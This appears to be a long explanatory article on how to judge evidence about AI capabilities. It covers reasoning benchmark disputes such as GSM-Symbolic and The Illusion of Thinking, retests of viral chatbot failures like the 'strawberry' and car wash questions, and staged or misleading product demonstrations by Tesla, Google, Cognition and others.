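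The re-evaluation did not cover OpenAI's models, any model with more than 30 billion parameters, or the irrelevant clauses. The basic method remains in use despite the dispute. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) applies it across languages, uses its own mixed model, and still reports how many points models lose on generated versions.

### When the irrelevant clause is relevant

The NoOp questions produced by far the largest drops, so the case against reasoning depends mostly on them. It therefore matters whether the added clauses really are irrelevant. Two of the examples that Mirzadeh and colleagues print differ greatly in this respect.

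In one example, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The listed prices are today's, so the total is $291. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is wrong. The other example concerns 10 loaves of bread at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. But the question makes the donation a condition, so a reader could reasonably assume it was meant to affect the answer.

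A retest in March 2026 suggests that such ambiguity accounts for much of the drop. Apple had not released the NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 GSM-Symbolic questions. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then answered them, and their accuracy fell about as far as in the original study. But a separate model, GPT-5.5, classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as irrelevant. In one of the rejected clauses, three of a basketball player's three-point baskets were later reclassified as two-pointers, which changes the player's total. On the 117 accepted questions, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which could be due to chance.

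This result also depends on selection, because an AI model decided which clauses were irrelevant. If a clause leads one model to do an unnecessary calculation, another model may also classify it as ambiguous, so the audit could have removed some fair but difficult questions along with the bad ones. A second, more lenient AI auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. That makes the result more believable, but human judges who had not seen the models' answers would be better.

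*GSM-Symbolic* still shows that many small open-weight models from 2024 did somewhat worse on fresh versions of GSM8K questions than on the originals, partly because the fresh versions had larger numbers. Models from that year also often used information they should have ignored, although the published drops in accuracy overstate this to the extent that the added clauses were ambiguous. These results don't show that language models cannot reason, because the strongest models' accuracy barely changed when the numbers did, and the weaker models failed for different reasons.

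### Puzzles that grow until the model fails

The second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made as large as the tester likes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

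A program checked every move, and each model had 25 tries at each puzzle size. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and between DeepSeek R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. On small puzzles the non-reasoning models did at least as well as the reasoning models. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero, which the paper calls a "complete accuracy collapse". As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the reasoning models also began to write out less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

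If a test keeps getting harder, any solver with some chance of error at each step will eventually score close to zero, so the size at which it fails and the way it fails are more informative than the collapse itself. A model that solves 97% of five-disk puzzles would solve about 78% of eight-disk puzzles if its error rate per move stayed the same. DeepSeek R1 solved 18%. On eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, but at that constant error rate a model would make 40 moves without a mistake 96% of the time. The models evidently became less reliable on each move as the puzzle grew, which needs an explanation.

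Two further results are harder to dismiss than the collapse. When Shojaee and colleagues put a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the model only had to carry it out, but it still failed at about the same number of disks. The same happened with the checkers puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, even though the same simple procedure solves both.

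### Too long to write out, or impossible to solve

The best-known objection, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days of the paper and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its first argument is that the models ran out of space or chose not to write out thousands of moves. Another user tested a model that stopped partway and wrote that it did so "to avoid making this too long".

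According to an early draft of the comment, the full answers would exceed the models' output limits at roughly seven or eight disks, where the collapse occurred. That calculation wrongly assumed that a model repeats the whole list of moves at every step. In the revised comment, Lawsen allows about ten tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) for each move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Lawsen concedes that most of the models failed well before that point, but maintains that they may have stopped early by choice. This could explain some of the incomplete lists, but not an illegal move 40 moves into a list of 255.

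Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reports very high accuracy in only a few trials. This is a real success, and in practice most people would want a program, but writing one is a different task from listing the moves. The recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have memorized it and still be unable to carry out its steps for 255 moves, which is roughly what Shojaee and colleagues found.

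Another objection in the comment is that the prompt for the block-stacking puzzle asked for the fewest possible moves, while the checking program accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution, so some models may have spent their effort on a requirement that was not checked.

The most damaging objection concerns the river-crossing puzzle, in which several actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for six or more pairs as well, and marked the models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles.

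### The reply and the replications

In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They write that the larger boat required for six pairs "fundamentally changes the problem structure", which acknowledges only indirectly that the original puzzles had no solution. Their main reply is that the impossible cases made little difference because most of the models were already failing with three pairs. That puzzle takes only 11 moves, which fit easily within any output limit.

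They also tested whether randomness in the models' answers caused the failures. With the randomness turned off, R1 failed the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks. With it on, R1 still solved some eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine, so the randomness helped slightly.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used only river puzzles that have a solution. The model had ten tries at each puzzle size. The table compares the two studies.

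| Pairs | People the boat holds | Is there a solution? | Shojaee and colleagues | Dellibarda Varela and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | yes, in 11 moves | most models failed | little difficulty |
| 4 or 5 | 3 | yes | most models failed | lowest success rates |
| 6 or more | 3 | no | marked as failures, later removed | not tested |
| up to 100 | 4 | yes | not tested | solved reliably |

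The first row weakens the Apple team's reply. The models the team tested did fail at three pairs, but another reasoning model from the same year had little trouble with the puzzle, so the failure cannot be a limit of reasoning models in general.

The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and nobody is ever left with the wrong agent. Repeating this pattern moves a hundred pairs in 197 crossings. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three have far fewer solutions, each of which needs careful planning, and Gemini did worst on these. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is. Shojaee and colleagues themselves caution against comparing difficulty between puzzles, and suggest that the models may have seen few large river puzzles in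 training.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi, asking for only a few moves at a time to avoid long answers. Each request started from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

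Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, removed another possible explanation for the failures by having a program track the disks, block illegal moves and show the model the new position after each move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed even earlier with this help than when they had to write out the whole solution at once. They tended to loop, returning to earlier positions and often repeating what they had done there.

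Su and colleagues' study was small. They ran each test only once, and the models that used the program were the ordinary versions, not the reasoning versions in dispute. Asking for one move at a time may also add a difficulty, because a model that could recite a complete solution from memory must find its place in it at each move. Still, two teams removed the need for long answers, and both found that models failed at about the same puzzle size as in Apple's tests or at a smaller one. Output length was therefore not the main cause of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

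*The Illusion of Thinking* gives fairly solid evidence that a few models from 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact and repetitive procedure by hand, even when the prompt contained the procedure. Their accuracy at each step also fell as the puzzle grew. These studies did not test the models of late 2026, so they don't show whether those models have the same weakness.

The paper's broader suggestion, that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", does not follow. Of the two puzzles that the replications covered, one was unsolvable at the larger sizes, and another model could manage it at three pairs. The other mostly tests whether a model can keep applying a known rule without losing its place. A model can be bad at that and still be good at finding proofs. The open problems that OpenAI's model solved in 2026 are evidence that at least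 one model is good at finding proofs.

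## Judging a failure that spreads on social media

The Apple teams reported which models they tested and how many times, while a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake usually shows little more than one reply. But repeating the question takes only minutes, so a viral failure is often easier to check than a paper.

### From millions of replies to one screenshot

Suppose a model gets a simple kind of question wrong once in 10,000 times, and people ask it ten million such questions a day. It will make about 1,000 errors a day. A few users will post the funny ones, and other people will share the funniest of those. If the developer makes the model ten times as reliable, there will still be about 100 errors a day to choose from. A steady flow of screenshots is therefore poor evidence that models aren't improving.

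A failure can go through several rounds of selection before it reaches a reader. Bored Panda's *AI Is Not Doing So Well And Here Are 57 Hilarious Examples* features r/stupidAI, a forum where people who are sceptical of AI share its most embarrassing mistakes. Its readers see 57 failures and no ordinary replies.

People hunting for failures also select among questions, and they can find one that a model fails nearly every time. Repeating the prompt distinguishes such a failure from a fluke. An error that happens once in 10,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in ten fresh tries. If it appears in eight of them, the model has a real problem with that question. The two best-known viral failures, about strawberries and a car wash, were repeatable.

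### The r's in "strawberry"

The question "How many r's are in strawberry?" spread widely around mid-2024, according to Cambridge Mathematics. Many models answered two. The usual explanation is that models read tokens instead of letters. GPT-4o, for example, splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry".

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 10,000 randomly chosen words. The models had to count every letter in each word, and the prompt included a sample answer for "strawberry" that gave the correct number of r's. GPT-4o did best but made a mistake on 17% of the words, and most models failed on more than half. Errors were much more common for letters that appear more than once in a word, so the three r's in "strawberry" were a typical hard case.

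*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) asked models how many times a given letter appears in a word. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, and the average for seven models was 77%. The way a word is split into tokens had little to do with counting errors, while the word's length and the number of times the letter appears mattered more. Counting was the easiest of the four tasks. Average accuracy was 32% when models had to give the position of a letter's last appearance, so the viral question had, if anything, made models look better at handling letters than they were.

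Neither team picked out words that models had failed on, so these percentages are fair estimates for English words in general. The studies didn't test people on the same words, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Shin and Kaneko in which models did worse than people on spelling tasks.

Later models improved unevenly. Gülen (2025) reported in *GPT-5.2 still counts two r’s in strawberry* that ChatGPT still got the question wrong that December. In January 2026 Rabe and colleagues wrote that many models had improved on the original question but that recent ones still got small variants wrong. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models in *SyntaxBench*, and several were almost always right about whether a letter appears in a string. Small models found it harder to count all the characters in a string.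 With four worked examples in the prompt, the smallest Qwen3.5 model counted correctly 70% of the time and the largest 96%. *SyntaxBench* did not test repeated letters, the main difficulty in "strawberry".

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user posted a question about whether someone who wants their car washed should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from home. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral had all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. The post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

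Wunderlich published a systematic retest, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, within days. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason, on default settings and without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a user's message). On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Over ten tries each, five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 were wrong every time, including GPT-5.2. GPT-5 was right seven times.

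Wunderlich writes that the results got worse with repetition, because only five of the 11 models that passed the first test were right ten times out of ten. But the overall success rate hardly changed, from 21% on the single try to 20% over the 530 later ones. Repetition showed which of the first answers were luck. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution, and then wrong in all ten repeats.

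Wunderlich also had the same question put to 10,000 people, with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the models did better. Some people surely tapped a button without thinking, but that would explain every wrong answer only if 57% of the participants had chosen at random. People who take more care do better. In *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained raters chose the right action 96.5% of the time on similar questions, though the team had kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

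The failure rate also depends on the instructions that accompany the question. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version with a distance of 100 metres, 20 times under each condition. The model was right 0 times with no system prompt, 6 times when the system prompt mentioned that the user's car was parked in the driveway, and 17 times when the prompt instead made it write down the situation and the task before answering. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tried the same method on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model was right in 100 of 100 tries when those instructions stood alone, but in only 0 of 20 when they were part of one longer prompt and 6 of 20 when they were part of another. A chatbot app has its own system prompt, so it may behave differently from the same model tested without one.

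### Close relatives of the car wash question

Li and colleagues examined seven open-weight models in detail, using six wordings of the question. Six of the models preferred "walk" in every wording. They switched to "drive" only when the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away, even though the car has to be there at any distance. The same weakness appeared in similar prompts about filling up at a petrol station or replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop, where these six models were right on only 9 of 72.

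The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "drive" in all six wordings, but it was right only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test. Li and colleagues used a longer distance and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two words instead of letting it write a reply, which may explain the different results.

They then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. One version of each pair has an unstated requirement, and the other has a small edit that removes it. The edited version of the car wash question, for example, might ask whether to walk or drive there to buy a gift card. The ten models tested, in versions from July 2026, did well on most questions with an unstated requirement. They were right 73% of the time when something had to be physically present, as in the car wash question, and at least 92% of the time for every other type. On average, the models chose "drive" only 46% of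 the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car.

Models do much worse on *SaliTrap*, a set of 1,145 questions from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). Each question asks for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes distracting numbers. A strong model tried each draft. If it noticed that the task was impossible, another model rewrote the question to make this harder to notice, and the team kept questions that produced failures. The table compares three models that took both tests.

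| | Li and colleagues: requirement applies | Li and colleagues: requirement removed | SaliTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 88% | 23.8% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | not reported |

Some of the difference comes from the tasks. Li and colleagues offered two options, while a model passes a SaliTrap question only if it identifies the problem and declines to carry on. Selecting questions that cause failures must also have lowered the SaliTrap scores. Wu and colleagues state that they did not design the test to estimate how often these failures occur in everyday use.

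### How to retest a viral failure

1. Find the exact prompt, product, model, date and settings. The product's name is often not enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, with smaller versions taking over once a user reaches a usage limit. Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick's complaint that someone who asks "GPT-5" sometimes gets the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) had to distinguish July and August versions of models with the same name.

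2. Repeat the prompt in fresh sessions, because earlier messages can influence a reply. Twenty tries are enough to recognise a common failure. If none of the 20 fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, so failing to reproduce a screenshot doesn't prove that it was faked.

3. Read some of the replies as well as counting them. Jo's first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive", found both in replies that discussed both options, and gave every condition a success rate of 0%.

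4. Change the wording and the incidental details, such as the distance.

5. Test close relatives of the question, chosen before seeing how the model answers them. For "strawberry", these could be 50 random words with a repeated letter. Someone who tries one fruit after another until the model fails is hunting for failures again.

6. Include twin questions with the opposite answer, and give the whole set to people under the same conditions.

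The "blueberry" post of August 2025 shows why the first two steps matter. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5, the sociologist Healy (2025) posted a conversation in which ChatGPT insisted that "blueberry" has three b's, even after he objected. He later added that one of his students had asked the same question and got the correct answer. ChatGPT's router may have sent the two conversations to different models, or the same model may have given different answers, and two conversations aren't enough to tell which.

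### Telling a patch from a repair

On 28 April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could handle both the strawberry and the car wash questions. Users quickly found that it still miscounted the r's in "cranberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple … test* (2026) and 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* both raised the suspicion that the answers were hard-coded. ChatGPT still told TechRadar's reporter to walk to the car wash, but 9to5Google's reporter found that problem fixed. This difference could be due to chance, because if a model is right half the time, two people who each ask once will get different results half the time.

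The "cranberry" error doesn't prove that OpenAI patched a single question. A model could have become much better at counting letters and still get that word wrong. To find out, one can test the old and new versions on the same set of related questions. A general repair raises accuracy across the set, while a patch raises it on the famous question and hardly anywhere else. A model could also have learned the famous answer from the many web pages that discuss it, without anyone at the company intending a patch. When TechRadar's reporter asked Grok about the car wash, it answered correctly and added that the question had become a popular test.

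Rabe and colleagues unintentionally show how little one famous question can reveal. They trained two small models that differed only in whether the input included information about each token's spelling. The model without this information counted two r's in "strawberry", and the model with it correctly counted three. On 2,450 other counting questions, the spelling information raised accuracy only from 12.6% to 27.4%, so testing "strawberry" alone would have made the improvement look much more complete than it was.

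A question may also become harder for models once it is famous. In a transcript from *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a reasoning model correctly counts three r's in "strawberry" but then writes, "I must be wrong because I remember strawberry having two Rs", before eventually giving the right answer. The model could have learned the wrong count from web pages about the mistake, although the transcript alone isn't enough to confirm this.

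The matched pairs also show when a model appears fixed only because it has learned to choose "drive" whether or not the car is needed. All ten models tested by Li and colleagues chose the cautious option when it was unnecessary more often than they missed a real requirement. One proposed remedy is to have the model list the necessary conditions before answering. On an earlier, less controlled set of 500 questions, this raised the share that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten tries from 66% to 75%. On the matched pairs, it did not change GPT-5.4's accuracy where a requirement applied, and it made the model act on absent requirements about 5 percentage points more often.

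### What a viral failure can show

Reproducing a failure is enough to show that it exists, and testing similar questions can sometimes show that models do poorly on a whole class of them. Researchers found such classes by following up on the strawberry and car wash questions, but neither question shows how often models fail in ordinary use. The 73% success rate on questions like the car wash one comes from a set in which every question had a hidden requirement, and nobody knows what share of users' questions have one.

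Healy gives a good reason to take trivial failures seriously. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 as having PhD-level expertise, and he argues that people who benefit from such hype cannot dismiss each failure as the user's naive mistake. His example shows that the product could not be trusted with every question a child can answer, but it is not evidence about how well GPT-5 does on PhD-level questions.

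None of these retests measured how viral posts change people's estimates of what AI can do. Readers might become too pessimistic about AI in general, or they might just learn not to rely on a chatbot for counting letters. To find out, researchers could show the posts to a random half of a group and ask everyone to predict how well a model will do on a set of ordinary tasks.

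## Judging a product demonstration

Anyone can retest a viral failure by typing in the same question, but a product demonstration often features a system that outsiders cannot use yet, so viewers have only the company's recording. A genuine recording of one success supports an existence claim. However, a recording can also mislead viewers about what was done or whether the system did it.

### Seven ways to mislead

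- **Choosing the best take.** The company films many attempts and shows one that worked. If a robot completes a task one time in ten, ten takes give it a 65% chance of at least one success.
- **Cutting delays.** Editing out the waiting makes a system look faster. This matters a great deal for a conversation and very little for a program that runs overnight.
- **Changing the prompts.** Viewers see a short question, but the system received a longer one with hints or worked examples.
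- **Preparing the setting.** The company maps the route or arranges the objects in advance, and the system may not work anywhere else.
- **Remote control.** A person out of sight steers the machine.
- **Human labour presented as automation.** People do the work behind the product while customers or investors believe that software does it.
- **Describing an easier task as a harder one.** The system does something real, but the description claims more.

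A product demonstration still shows that the system did the task at least once if the company chose the best take and cut out delays. It shows less if the company changed the prompts, prepared the setting or exaggerated the description, because the system then succeeded at something easier than viewers think. If a person controlled the robot remotely, the recording is evidence about the robot's motors and hands but not about its AI.

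### Tesla's self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X apparently driving itself through California streets. It opened with text saying that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, the chief executive, promoted it on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

In 2021 the New York Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that Tesla had mapped the route for its self-driving demo in advance. Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, confirmed this under oath in 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Claims Journal (2023) reports that the team made a 3D map of a fixed route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, that drivers took control during test runs, and that a car hit a fence while the team was trying to show it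 parking with nobody inside. Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies* adds that the team needed several takes to get a run without human intervention.

Elluswamy testified that the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. When asked whether it showed how a production car performed at the time, he answered, "It does not." Tesla did not respond to a request for comment on the testimony. Its website stated that its driver-assistance features did not make a car autonomous.

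Internal emails later showed that Musk dictated the video's opening text, according to The Star's *Musk oversaw video that exaggerated Tesla's self-driving capabilities* (2023). In an email quoted by Gizmodo, he told the team that it was "fine to hardcode some of it" and that he would be telling the world what the car *will* be able to do. But the published text was in the present tense. The same footage would have been a fair preview if the text had used the future tense and mentioned the map.

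The video has since come up in several court cases. In 2023 a Florida judge allowed the estate of Jeremy Banner, who died in a crash with Autopilot on, to seek punitive damages. InsideEVs' *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective* quotes the judge as saying that nothing in the video indicated that it was "aspirational". An appeals court reversed the ruling in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025). The opinion holds that punitive damages require negligence equivalent to manslaughter, and cites Tesla's repeated warnings to drivers. It does not discuss how Tesla made the video.

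Tesla lost a second Florida case, over a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) notes that Tesla staged parts of the video, that a car crashed during the filming, and that there was no evidence that the driver in the 2019 crash had seen the video. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) describes the main dispute as one about design, such as whether Autopilot should have worked on that road at all. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which is not a finding that the video caused the crash. Marquette Law School reported that the judgment was for more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside, according to Horvitz & Levy's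 *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026).

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to watch a person's hands and answer spoken questions immediately. It identified a rubber duck, tracked a ball under moving cups and invented a guessing game using a map. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that the video had 1.6 million views.

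Gemini had actually received still images and typed prompts. Google explained much of this on the day of the release in *How it's Made*, a blog post by Chen (2023), one of its creative directors. When Gemini was shown only a picture of a fist, it described a person knocking on a door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when it was given all three hand positions and the words "Hint: it's a game". For the cup trick, the prompt numbered the cups, gave the ball's starting position and worked through two example swaps. Chen acknowledged that Gemini sometimes got this puzzle wrong, for instance when the person swapped two empty cups.

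Chen's post differs most from the video on the map game. In the video, the user asks Gemini to think of a game, but in the post, the user explains the whole game and gives a sample turn with a right and a wrong guess. That prompt only requires Gemini to follow rules, which is much easier than inventing them. The BBC concluded from the post that Gemini had not invented the game, but the post covers only "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video, so Gemini could have suggested the game in another run.

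Google made some disclosures in the video itself. According to DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023), the opening text mentioned "showing it a series of images", though DailyAI missed this on first viewing. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* quotes a note that Google had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers.

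Google vice president Sissie Hsiao defended the video at a conference a few days later. She called it "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the Gemini project, also pointed critics to the blog post, according to Android Authority.

Hsiao's defence addresses the charge that Google made up Gemini's replies, but not the complaint that viewers heard one prompt while the model had received another. Google disclosed that it had shortened the delays, which is ordinary editing. It also disclosed the still images, but in a line that was easy to miss and that the rest of the video seemed to contradict. Viewers had to find the blog post to learn about the hints and worked examples. Assembly reported that Google had edited together successful responses, and Chen's post gives no count of the unsuccessful ones.

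### Devin's freelance job

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an AI agent for programming. Wu (2024) wrote in the launch announcement, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, that the company had tried giving Devin real jobs on the freelance site Upwork "and it could do those too!" The accompanying video showed Devin writing and debugging code to run a computer vision model, then compiling a report. Futurism quotes Cognition's claim that Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks".

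In April, the software engineer Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the original job. The customer had asked for instructions on setting up the model, not for code. Some of the bugs Devin fixed were in files that did not exist in the public code it was supposed to use, so Devin had apparently written those files itself. The public code also came with a page of instructions that made most of the programming unnecessary. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* quotes his criticism that Devin "didn't complete the advertised task".

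Devin did write and debug code in the video, but the customer had asked for something else, so the video is not evidence that Devin could earn money on Upwork.

The launch announcement also gave a much more useful result, that Devin had solved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. In January 2025 the research lab Answer.AI reported its own trial in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. Devin succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive.

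That is a success rate of 15%, close to Cognition's own figure of 13.86%. The match is partly luck, since the tasks were different and a sample of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Still, a reader who had ignored the video and remembered Cognition's figure would have had roughly the right expectations. The 85% failure rate in TweakTown's headline counts the inconclusive tasks as failures, whereas Answer.AI reported a failure rate of 70%.

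### People behind the machine

Several of Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event near Los Angeles in October 2024. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Tesla staff had controlled some of the robots' abilities remotely. In one guest's recording, the voice coming from a robot acknowledged that a human was assisting it. Guests could therefore learn this by asking, but most people who saw the clips online could not tell which actions were autonomous.

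Musk had been clearer that January, when he posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt. He followed it with a message that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously, although people who saw only the video would have missed it.

In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid for the home. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal reported that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset had controlled Neo during every task in the demonstration she saw. 1X was open about this and planned to offer customers remote operators for chores that Neo could not do alone. Stern's readers therefore knew that the demonstration showed the robot's hardware and a proposed service, but very little of its autonomy.

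Human labour is harder to spot in software. The company behind the shopping app Nate promised that AI would complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. Prosecutors alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand. An investor who tried the app would have received the goods and might well have concluded that the AI worked.

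### When the ability arrives later

Much of what these companies staged has since become possible. James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that by September 2026 Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than a million miles without a supervisor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, lists eight cities in Texas and Florida where the service runs. In November 2026, the cars still had supervising drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla filmed the 2016 video, because of California's rules.

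The opening text of Tesla's video described what the car was doing in 2016, so a robotaxi in 2026 cannot make it accurate. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that represented Tesla in the Banner appeal, describes the company's claims about Autopilot as aspirational statements that "have since proven true". Later success does support a forecast, because it shows that Tesla's engineers were working toward something achievable. It also shows that anyone who took the staging as proof that cars would never drive themselves was wrong.

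The delay also matters to people who paid in the meantime. In August 2025 a federal court allowed some California buyers to sue Tesla as a group over its claim that every car it made had the hardware for full self-driving. *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) reports that the lead plaintiff had paid an extra $8,000, and that Musk said in 2024 that older cars might need new hardware. The ruling did not decide whether Tesla deceived anyone. But if the older cars do need an upgrade, the success of newer ones would not show that the original claim was true.

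Gemini and coding agents caught up faster. AI Engineer's *Building a Multimodal Study Agent with Gemini*, based on a 2026 talk by a Google DeepMind engineer, describes a version of Gemini that takes audio and video input and can interact in real time. The best agents have reached 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a curated part of the benchmark on which Devin scored 13.86%. A demonstration exposed as misleading is good evidence about a company's candour and about what its system could do at the time, but a poor guide to what AI will be able to do two years later.

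### Demonstrations that come with a success rate

Two robot results from November 2026 include success rates, which the videos left out. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

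The 96% success rate is impressive because the robot worked on real production lines. But it comes from one kind of job, in a proof of concept that the developer arranged, so it doesn't show how well the robot would do other factory work or housework. If the rate is per part, and errors are independent, the robot would pack a box of 20 parts without a mistake only 44% of the time. The number of attempts also matters, since 24 successes out of 25 are compatible with a true rate as low as 80%, while 960 out of 1,000 would put it at about 95% or higher.

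The 61% covers more varied work, and an outside firm chose the tasks. But a simulation leaves out many of the problems that arise with real objects and motors, and ten tasks are a small sample of what a humanoid might do. The same total could also come from very different patterns of success, as with the imaginary models that all scored 60%. A buyer could trust a robot with six tasks if it always succeeded at them, but would have to supervise it on every task if it succeeded only six times in ten at each.

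The two figures don't show which model is better, because the tasks, robots and testers were all different. Each is still more informative than a highlight reel, because it includes failures.

### Checks for a demonstration

1. **Is the recording continuous?** The best evidence is one uncut take at normal speed, with the full prompt on screen. This would have exposed the differences between Google's video and what Gemini received. It would not have revealed Tesla's map or its earlier takes.

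2. **How many takes were there?** A company that gives both the number of attempts and the number of successes has turned a demonstration into a small test. A live event prevents the company from picking the best take afterwards, but it can still rehearse, and the Optimus event shows that a live performance can involve remote control.

3. **Who chose the task and the setting?** An outsider should be able to pick the task on the day, or at least change it by moving the objects or closing a street on the route. If the company claims to have done a customer's job, the customer's original request should be available for comparison.

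4. **What did people do before, during and after?** Useful answers are specific: how often someone intervened, how many operators there were for each machine, and whether they could steer it or only give advice. Tesla's million miles show that the robotaxis are in regular use, but a mileage total alone does not answer these questions.

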